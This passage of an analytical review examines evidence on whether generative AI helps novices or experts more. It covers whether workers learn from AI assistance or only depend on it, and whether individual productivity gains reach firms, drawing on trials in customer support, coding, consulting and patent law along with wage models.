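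As AI improves, p should rise for everybody, but newcomers may still not catch up with veterans. Suppose both workers on the large task now get usable output 95% of the time. The newcomer's average falls from 400 minutes without AI to 110 with it, and the veteran's falls from 240 to 42. The newcomer saves more minutes, but he goes from taking 1.7 times as long as the veteran to taking 2.6 times as long. Most of the remaining work is briefing and checking, and he is slower at both. Better AI would close the gap only if it also made those steps easier for him.

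### Directing the AI and checking its work

Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that people who knew the subject reached their goal more often than novices. The Kenyan owners also needed judgement to pick the right advice. Both results suggest that gains depend on how well people can specify what they want and recognise whether they have got it.

The self-study experiment by Anand and Idan suggests that this ability is not the same as domain expertise. They recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. They randomly assigned the students to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or anything except a language model.

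On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% of the points and the other group 48%. Neither grades (p = 0.59) nor prior knowledge (p = 0.2) detectably affected how much students gained from ChatGPT, but skill at using AI did. Beginners gained more than advanced students only if they were also good at using AI. They had room to improve because they knew less, but they needed skill with the tool to do so.

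This result is weak evidence for employers because the outcome was an exam score, not work, and the study is too small to show that prior knowledge makes no difference. Anand and Idan also describe their measure of AI skill as students' own assessment in one place and as inferred from students' behaviour in another. Finally, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only 9 from the group with it. The comparison understates the benefit of ChatGPT if those who left were mostly weak students, and overstates it if they were mostly strong.

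The study also tested ways to help beginners use ChatGPT. Those who received a map of the main concepts and a suggested order for studying them scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without this help. Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points instead of 22. The increase in the average score was only weakly significant, but students with little AI skill seemed to benefit most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. This suggests that beginners needed good questions to ask more than they needed extra time with the tool.

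Skill at directing and checking AI does not fully explain who gains. The programmers in METR's study knew their projects extremely well and read AI-written code carefully, yet they took longer with AI. In Argentina, more educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions but gained less from it. In the model, a high p helps little if h is already small.

### Trust, and what medical coders' experience shows

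Workers can also miss out on gains because they don't trust the tool enough to use it. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2019), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied this among medical coders, who read patients' records and assign standard codes to diagnoses and treatments. The researchers built a non-generative AI tool for a publicly traded company and followed its use on individual charts.

Wang and colleagues separated experience with a specific task from seniority, which most studies combine. Coders who had done more of the task gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to senior coders' lower trust in the AI, probably caused by their broader responsibilities, rather than to seniority itself.

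Senior employees "tend to shy away from AI because they see the risks", Agarwal said in *Contrary To Common Belief, Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), an announcement by INFORMS, the publisher of *Management Science*. According to the announcement, senior coders were more sensitive to the AI's imperfections, and new workers with little task experience were at a disadvantage.

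A long-serving coder may have both high task experience and high seniority, and the two effects could cancel out. A study that grouped all such people as "experienced" might find no gain, which would wrongly suggest that experience makes no difference. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate task experience from rank, because the researchers describe seniority as broad experience, which may include length of service as well as job level.

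If senior coders have to answer for mistakes that reach a client or an insurer, a hidden error harms them more than it harms a junior colleague. They may then be right to check every code or ignore the tool, even though this lowers their measured productivity. A smaller gain therefore does not prove that they trusted the AI too little.

Trust seems to have mattered less in other studies. Long-serving support agents followed fewer suggestions at first, but this explained only a small part of their smaller gain. Heavy use doesn't guarantee a gain, as the results for less experienced programmers on GitHub showed.

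Differences in uptake may still help to explain why AI looks more equalising in experiments than in the wider economy. Experimenters usually give everyone in the AI group the tool and show them how to use it. In ordinary workplaces, managers use AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff, according to a Boston Consulting Group survey that Imas cites. Even if a tool helps weaker workers more per use, stronger workers could gain more overall by using it more often.

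### What happens when harder problems pass upward?

The explanations so far treat each worker separately, but in many firms juniors handle ordinary problems and pass the difficult ones to someone who knows more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) use a mathematical model to study how AI affects such firms and people's pay.

In their model, each person has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems he or she can solve alone. Someone with z = 0.6 gets stuck on 40% of problems and can ask an expert for help. Each question takes up some of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. The number of workers one expert can support is:

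n = 1 / (d(1 − z))

Here d is the time an expert spends on each question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. If d is 0.5, an expert can support 5 workers whose z is 0.6, or 10 whose z is 0.8. More knowledgeable workers ask fewer questions, so one expert can help more of them. Before AI, competition therefore sorts less knowledgeable people into routine work and more knowledgeable people into answering questions, and it matches the best experts with the best workers.

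Ide and Talamàs then add AI that has one fixed level of knowledge and is available in large quantities. They call it non-autonomous if it can only give advice, and their example is the customer-support assistant. They call it autonomous if it can also take on problems by itself. Autonomous AI is "basic" if it knows as much as someone who did routine work before AI was added, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who answered questions.

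The table shows wages calculated from their equations with the values they use in their charts. Knowledge is spread evenly across the population and d is 0.5. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems and only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems and works by itself | 0.27 | 2.00 |
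| AI solves 85% of problems and only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| AI solves 85% of problems and works by itself | 0.43 | 2.00 |

An AI adviser raises pay for workers at the bottom because it gives them answers they lack without competing for their work. It does compete with the experts at the top, whose job was to answer questions. Those experts lose in this example, but they could gain if it used different values.

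Basic autonomous AI has the opposite effect. The best experts stop helping junior staff and supervise AI workers instead. Some people who did routine work move up to answer junior staff's questions. Those who remain at the bottom therefore get help from less knowledgeable colleagues, while competing with AI for work. Advanced autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable workers because they can ask it questions. They gain less than they would from an equally capable AI that could only give advice, because firms must pay more for AI that could be working by itself.

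Advanced autonomous AI can hurt people with mid-level knowledge the most. Anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, because firms can replace that person with it. Some former experts also move back to routine work. If knowledge rises with seniority, the most junior and most senior staff should gain and those between them should lose, a pattern that a comparison of juniors with seniors could easily miss.

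As evidence for the co-worker case, Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 study by Berger and colleagues, which found that advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT while those for executives rose. This pattern fits basic autonomous AI, but ChatGPT at the time mainly answered questions, which makes it closer to an adviser, and employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons. Ide and Talamàs also mention reports, which they call anecdotal, that junior analysts in investment banks have less contact with senior partners as AI takes over shared work.

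The model leaves out the work of checking AI output. In the model, an AI that cannot solve a problem passes it to a person or fails visibly, and never returns a convincing wrong answer. If an expert had to check everything the AI produced, and not only the problems it could not solve, she could supervise far fewer AI workers and would gain much less. The model is also about wages across a whole economy, so a study of one company's output cannot confirm or refute it.

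### Does AI take over the expert or the routine part of a job?

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, focus on the tasks in a job rather than the ranks in a firm. They assume that a person can do any task at or below their own level of expertise, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. To enter the occupation, a person therefore needs enough expertise to do the hardest remaining task.

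When machines take over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job. Employment rises, but pay falls because the old expertise is no longer scarce. When machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is more demanding, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) illustrate this with an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks and becomes more productive in both cases.

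Taxi driving is an example of a job that lost its expert part. Thompson told MIT Sloan that drivers once stood out by knowing the local streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

Autor and Thompson also compare two American clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as calculating prices but still did the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

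The researchers tested whether this holds more widely by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were. "Elasticity", for instance, is uncommon and used mostly in economics. An increase in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment growth per decade, for a given change in the number of tasks. Adding 10% more tasks went with about 14% higher growth. Wages rose in occupations where the required expertise rose.

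The word measure is crude. It underrates executives, whose official task descriptions are vague, and would overrate a word like "mop" because it seldom appears in print. Autor and Thompson correct for some of these errors. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because computers made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

In customer support, the theory predicts that new workers will produce more and long-serving ones will lose their advantage, because the AI assistant supplies part of what an experienced worker knows. Companies can then hire people with less experience. If an AI agent writes routine code and leaves design and review to people, the theory predicts fewer jobs for junior programmers and higher pay for senior ones. The same AI model could have the first effect in one occupation and the second in another, and the effect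 within an occupation could change as the tools change.

These are extrapolations, because the data end before generative AI and compare whole occupations rather than junior and senior workers within them. A suggestion tool also does not remove a task in the way the theory assumes. Support agents still have to diagnose the fault, and the assistant still depends on new examples from its best users.

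Both theories imply that higher output need not raise pay. A newcomer may solve a third more problems with AI and still earn less than her predecessor did if the same tool lets many other people do the job.

### Do suggestion tools help novices and agents help experts?

There is some evidence that suggestion tools help novices and AI agents help experts. The customer-support assistant, a suggestion tool, helped newcomers most, and the Copilot trials are weaker evidence of the same pattern. In Sarkar's study of Cursor, less experienced developers accepted more of its autocompletions, while more experienced ones accepted more of its agent's code. Ide and Talamàs give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern, at least for basic AI.

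Several results contradict it. Google's 2024 coding tools, which included code completion and were not mainly agents, reportedly helped experienced developers more. The Kenyan adviser only answered questions, yet it helped stronger business owners. The GitHub study that found more output among experienced programmers ended in 2024, before coding agents became common. METR's experts, by contrast, could use Cursor's agent in early 2025 and worked more slowly.

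The evidence about agents is also weaker than the summary implies, since neither Sarkar's study nor Anthropic's shows that experts gained more than novices.

One coding study is hard to classify as a test of an assistant or an agent. In 2024 Gambacorta and colleagues studied CodeFuse at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company. Junior programmers wrote more lines of code with it, while senior programmers showed no significant change. CodeFuse probably worked more like an assistant, since the study predates the spread of modern coding agents. Imas, however, calls it an AI coding agent, which would make the result a counterexample.

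None of the studies discussed so far measures how much each worker gains from a suggestion tool and from an AI agent on the same tasks. Most of the results for suggestion tools come from 2020 to 2024, and most of those for agents come from 2025 and 2026. In between, the underlying models improved greatly, and researchers moved from studying short chats and small pieces of code to studying larger projects. Any of these changes could explain why experience seems to matter differently for agents than for suggestion tools. Ide and Talamàs call for studies that separate the effects of AI advisers and AI co-workers.

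The time-saving condition suggests that the type of tool matters mainly because it affects which tasks people delegate. A newcomer who asks an agent to fix one clearly described fault is much like the newcomer with the short task, because she can save plenty of time and can see whether the fault is gone. If she asks it to redesign the program, she may not know what to request or how to judge the result. An expert might do well with the redesign but waste time delegating the small repair.

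A fair comparison would give each worker a mix of small and large tasks, some familiar and some not, and randomly assign them to do each one alone, with a suggestion tool or with an agent. Both tools would run on the same AI model. The researchers would record the time spent on briefing and checking, count failed attempts and check for hidden errors. They could then tell whether experts gain more from agents themselves or from large tasks that they understand well.

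## Do workers learn from the assistance or only depend on it?

With the assistant, a new support agent can perform like a longer-serving colleague, but she may only be passing on the tool's suggestions without having learned what that colleague knows. Her output looks the same either way. The difference shows when the tool fails or can't answer a customer's problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the assistant to satellite navigation, whose users learn less about the layout of a place than people who use a map.

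### What happened when the assistant failed

The customer-support assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, which gave the researchers an accidental test. Agents who had logged in before a crash, for example, could keep getting suggestions while others working at the same time lost them. On 10 September 2020, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The tool normally made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%.

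Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the developer's fault reports to identify the largest outages, then compared chats during them with chats from before the agents had the assistant. When the assistant was working, chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before. During outages, they were still 15% to 25% shorter.

The timing of this gain suggests learning. When the tool was working, chats became shorter at once and then stayed at about the same length. During outages, agents with one month of use were hardly faster than before they had the assistant, while those with three months were clearly faster. This is what one would expect if the suggestions help from the first day but new habits take months to form.

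Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start were faster during outages. Those who often ignored them showed no improvement, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learn by trying a recommended question or a warmer phrase and seeing how the customer reacts. In weekly coaching, managers covered only a few chats and often told agents to work faster without explaining how.

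The evidence is thin because outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. The chats during outages may also have been different, and perhaps easier. Agents are unlikely to have saved more time without the tool than with it, so the 15% to 25% is some evidence that part of the gain lasted, but not a reliable measure of how much.

The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, because they did not know which individual chats had ended in a solution. An agent who had learned to diagnose faults would look the same as one who had learned to end chats quickly. Some of the improvement between one and three months may also have come from ordinary practice. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may have been keener to improve.

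Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not break down the outage results by tenure, so it is unknown whether newcomers, who gained the most while the tool was working, also kept the largest gains during outages.

### Consultants who borrowed a data scientist's skills

A trial at Boston Consulting Group tested what people retain after using AI for work they could not do before. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports on 573 consultants, most of whom had no coding experience. The researchers randomly assigned some to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and the rest to use Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and other public resources. Both groups had 20 minutes of training in their tools.

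Each consultant then attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction. The firm would normally have given such work to a data scientist, and the researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not complete them by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT outscored the others by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those of them who already had some coding skill matched the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI, on coding and statistics.

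When all the consultants later answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, those who had used it earlier did no better than the rest. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

The ChatGPT users may still have learned something. The other consultants presumably learned from spending the same time on the same tasks, and the ChatGPT users ended up knowing about as much while producing much better work. However, they were less accurate than the other group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which makes it harder to know which of its answers to check.

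The paper's participant counts are a weakness. It reports that 986 consultants took part and 487 submitted work, but its abstract gives 573. If different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, the comparison between those who remained is less reliable.

### Programmers learning a new library

A trial published by Anthropic in early 2026 did find a loss of learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked, and the other half had only instructions and examples. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

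Participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although it also describes this gap as 17%. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss could be small or severe. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

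The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to check code written by an AI model. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library behaves.

Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but they were beginners only with this library. Of the 52, 29 reported at least seven years of coding experience and only four reported three years or less. The average score was lower with AI at every level of coding experience, so experience did not clearly prevent lower scores, though the groups are too small to compare properly.

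Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
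| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI, and took no longer than most other AI users. Those who had the AI do the work scored far lower. But participants chose their own approach, so the table does not prove that those who delegated would have learned more by asking questions. People who already found the library confusing may have been more likely to ask for the answer.

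Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150 each, so participants had little reason besides the quiz to study the code. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not test what participants would remember a month later.

### Three months of practice in patent law

Both trials were too short to resemble learning a job. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A randomly chosen two-thirds of them received an AI writing tool from Google. The trial ran between May 2025 and February 2026.

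The lawyers drafted patents for invented products after about 10 days and again after about 90. Attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to the tool raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second, with larger gains for lawyers who had spent less than seven years in practice.

After the second draft, everyone had to correct a badly flawed patent application without AI. Its mistakes included words such as "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Among lawyers with at least seven years in practice, those who had the tool for the three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who didn't. Less experienced lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the tool led to more strong scores and more weak ones in this group.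 Autor told Fortune that AI was a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

If that is right, AI narrows the gap in what people produce but widens the gap in what they can do without it. The evidence for the widening is weak, because only 24 of the less experienced lawyers took the test without AI and just seven of those were in the comparison group, according to Park's Korean-language summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026).

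With only seven people in the comparison group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the less experienced lawyers would extend about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate. They could have gained as much as their seniors did, or lost substantially. The difference between the estimates for less experienced and senior lawyers would have a standard error of about 0.5, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.45. Statistical adjustment may make the published analysis somewhat more precise than this calculation, but the comparison group is still small.

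The average across all the lawyers is more reliable. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, reports a difference of 0.32 standard deviations in favour of those who had used AI, which makes a large general loss of skill unlikely.

The choice of test may also have favoured experienced lawyers. Park reports that the researchers thought correcting a draft was close to the work senior lawyers normally do without AI. The flawed application was AI-generated, so three months of checking a tool's output may have been good practice for this test. A test of drafting without AI might have given a different result. Google built the tool, paid for the trial and employs six of the seven authors.

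### Why some people learned and others did not

The findings differ partly because workers had used the tools for different lengths of time. Even in customer support, agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before they had it. The consultants had used ChatGPT for a few hours, and the programmers had used their assistant for about half an hour. Support agents tested on their first afternoon with the tool would probably have shown no lasting gain either.

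How much workers learn also depends on how they use the AI. Support agents who followed the AI's suggestions most closely learned the most, while programmers who relied on AI most learned the least. A programmer who pastes in a complete solution learns only that it runs, but a support agent has usually read a suggested reply before sending it, and the customer answers within minutes. If the reply was a good question, the agent sees it work and can ask it again in the next chat.

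*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also links help that replaces people's own reasoning to weaker learning. Participants asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. In the Argentine experiment, by contrast, people who had used AI could explain their answers as well as those who had worked alone, but they had to understand a case to write about it.

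If less experienced patent lawyers do learn less than new support agents, feedback could also explain why. A weakness in a patent may stay hidden until someone challenges it in court years later. An experienced lawyer can judge a suggested sentence immediately and learn from it, but a beginner needs someone else to tell them whether it is good. No trial has tested this by giving some beginners AI alone and others AI with regular feedback from a senior colleague.

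The studies also measured different things, speed at a familiar job in the outage analysis and understanding of a new subject in the quizzes. Support agents could have become faster by learning useful phrases, without understanding the software any better.

### Do people trained with AI become capable senior workers?

No study has yet followed workers for long enough to show whether those who learn their job with AI build skills of their own or only depend on it. The customer-support study and the patent trial cover only a few months of use. *Generative AI in Action* leaves long-run learning at Alibaba to future research.

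The longest record comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Most users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among those who had also qualified for elite student competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, while others use it to avoid practising. But the slower improvement may also reflect people turning to AI when they were already losing interest, and contest puzzles are a small part of a programmer's job.

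Better evidence is scarce, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), because experiments can test what people learn but include few people, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but show only how they use the tool. An employer that tracks only output would not notice if its trainees had stopped learning.

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that the current gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before it existed, and may fade as they retire. The outage evidence gives some reason to doubt this forecast. The loss would also matter less in a call centre where most staff leave within a year, because few newcomers would have become veterans anyway. A law firm, however, relies on today's beginners to check its work in ten years' time.

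To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, test both groups unaided every year, and track those who leave. Given METR's trouble recruiting programmers, few trainees are likely to agree to go without AI for years.

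## Do individual gains become output for firms and the economy?

A worker can get much more done with AI without raising her employer's output by the same amount. A colleague may have to check the extra work before anyone can use it, and customers may not want what she has made. The clearest evidence comes from software, because researchers can follow work from lines of code to a finished product and see whether people use it.

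### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on use of its AI tools to follow more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a developer who never adopted it and had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. A comparison group from the same year would have included hidden AI users, because many people use AI in private projects without leaving a public trace.

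The table shows how much developers' weekly output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted a suggestion tool, an agent they supervised in real time, or an autonomous agent.

| Stage of production | Suggestion tools | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
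| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

In the study's headline results, shown in the last column, commits rose by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. These totals add up effects on different people, since the users of suggestion tools adopted them in 2022 and the users of agents adopted those in 2025. Demirer and colleagues did not measure any group moving from no AI to all three tools.

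Developers may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that commits stayed about 23% higher after people adopted it. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, timing would explain only a small part of the 109% gain from supervised agents. It could explain much of the 36% gain from suggestion tools, though that gain is in line with the Copilot trials at three companies.

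The figures for releases are the least certain in the table. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimates for users of GitHub Copilot's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero. The analysis also excludes most developers, because it leaves out anyone who had published no releases in the eleven weeks before adopting the tool. It therefore misses people who published their first program because AI made it possible, many of whom may be beginners.

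Less active developers gained more in percentage terms, but they added fewer commits. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. The least active quarter had been making about 0.4 commits a week and gained less than one, while the most active had been making about 21 and gained about 13. The gap between them therefore grew in number of commits, although it narrowed in relative terms. Activity on public GitHub is also a poor guide to seniority or skill.

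### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bottleneck. Each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding whether a version is ready to release. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, the people at later stages receive more code but have no more time to review and release it.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so if people's time became 10% more expensive relative to code, a firm would change the ratio of the two by only about 2.5%. At zero, a firm would need both in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels.

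Their formula for how a gain passes from one stage to the next is:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If output at one stage grows by a factor of A, output at the next grows by a factor of G. The estimated θ of 0.75 means that a 1% rise at the earlier stage initially produces a 0.75% rise at the next.

Suppose a team writes twice as much code but puts the same total effort into review as before. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3, and G is (0.75 × 2⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.43, so the team completes only 43% more reviewed changes. The table shows the result for other elasticities.

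| Elasticity of substitution | Twice as much code | Ten times as much code | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +43% | +59% | +59% |
| 0.5 | +60% | +208% | +300% |
| 1 | +68% | +462% | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.25, the team gains almost as much from ten times the code as from unlimited code, because its reviewers can't keep up with either. The gain shrinks further at each later stage. Doubling the code produces a gain of 43% after one stage, 25% after two and 8% after five.

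For suggestion tools, the formula turns the 228% rise in lines of code into a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% in the data. Demirer and colleagues chose σ and θ to fit these results, so the match is not independent evidence for the bottleneck. AI also tends to write longer code than people do, which may exaggerate the gain at the first stage. The formula holds human effort fixed at the later stages, but a developer who saves time writing code could spend some of it reviewing.

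Supervised agents raised output at the middle stages more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code. This makes sense if they also help prepare commits and pull requests. If AI also takes over more of the reviewing and releasing, a larger share of the gain should reach the finished product.

### Who reviews twice as much code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, and its developers mainly used Cursor and later Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

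The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the estimated gain from AI.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with co-workers in the same month, and estimate that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The estimated gain averaged about 22% over all the months after adoption. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give estimates of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. Few such people remained by 2026, and they may have benefited from shared AI tools, such as automated reviewers.

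The company also supplied job titles, so the study can compare gains by seniority. Pull requests rose by 27% for engineers below senior rank, 42% for senior engineers, 39% for staff engineers (the rank above senior) and 38% for principal engineers. The differences among these four ranks are not statistically significant. Pull requests rose by 86% for managers, many of whom had written little code before. These estimates are probably too high because they adjust less fully for company-wide changes, but they give no sign that junior engineers gained most.

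The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than similar ones by the same person. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden fall in quality. That measure would not detect hidden faults or code that becomes harder to maintain.

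He et al. do not report the rank of the reviewers, but in most firms senior engineers do much of the reviewing. Suppose one of them works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them reviewing other people's code. If the amount of code doubles and she reviews it as carefully as before, she needs 20 hours, which cuts the time for her own work from 30 hours to 20. Her own output would then fall by a third while her junior colleagues' output doubled, so a researcher would have to measure both to find the effect on the firm.

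She could instead review less carefully, which seems closer to what happened at this company. Her own output would then hold up, and any harm would appear later as faults in the code. In both cases her judgement becomes scarcer relative to code, so she may become more valuable to the firm even if AI doesn't raise her own measured output. That advantage would shrink if AI reviewers became good enough to replace her.

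Counts of pull requests also leave out the cost of the tools. At this company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That is small compared with an engineer's salary, but Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### More apps, but no more use of them

Even released software has little economic value if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted new programs on four large marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before coding agents spread in 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Monthly releases on Google's Play Store recovered after a long decline, from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. Releases did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop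 programs.

Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the three marketplaces where Demirer and colleagues could track it. They counted downloads on two of the marketplaces and ratings on Apple's, because Apple does not publish download numbers. The share of new apps on Apple's marketplace with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

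Many of the additional apps may not be very good. But people also have limited time to find and try new apps, so use could stay flat even if the new apps were as good as earlier ones, and three months may be too short for a good app to attract users. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could be very valuable. For example, a program might halve the time a hospital needs to schedule its nurses.

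### How many workers use AI?

Most trials compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't, but a firm's output depends on all its staff. If 40% of workers use a tool and each produces 15% more, total output rises by 6%, assuming all workers were equally productive beforehand. If that 15% gain applies to only half of their work, the rise is 3%.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use in a nationally representative American survey. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they regularly did and which they used generative AI for. Workers used AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used it.

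Managers and people in business, finance and computing used generative AI most. Clerical and administrative workers used it less than expected, given how much of their work it could do. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills or face stricter rules on privacy and compliance. If AI helps less skilled workers most in routine office work, as it did in customer support, slow uptake in these jobs would limit both total output and any narrowing of gaps between workers.

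Employers can influence uptake. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Some of this difference may arise because employers promote chatbots where staff are already keen on them.

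### Do the gains show up in pay or productivity statistics?

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and working hours up to December 2024. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, and made the same comparison between workplaces. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 2%. They found no gain in earnings even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits.

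Chatbots may still have raised productivity, because workers can produce more without earning more, especially if their employer keeps the proceeds or all its competitors have the same tool. Workers can also spend the time they save on other tasks, as 85% of Danish users said they did. Some of those tasks were new ones that AI had created, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use.

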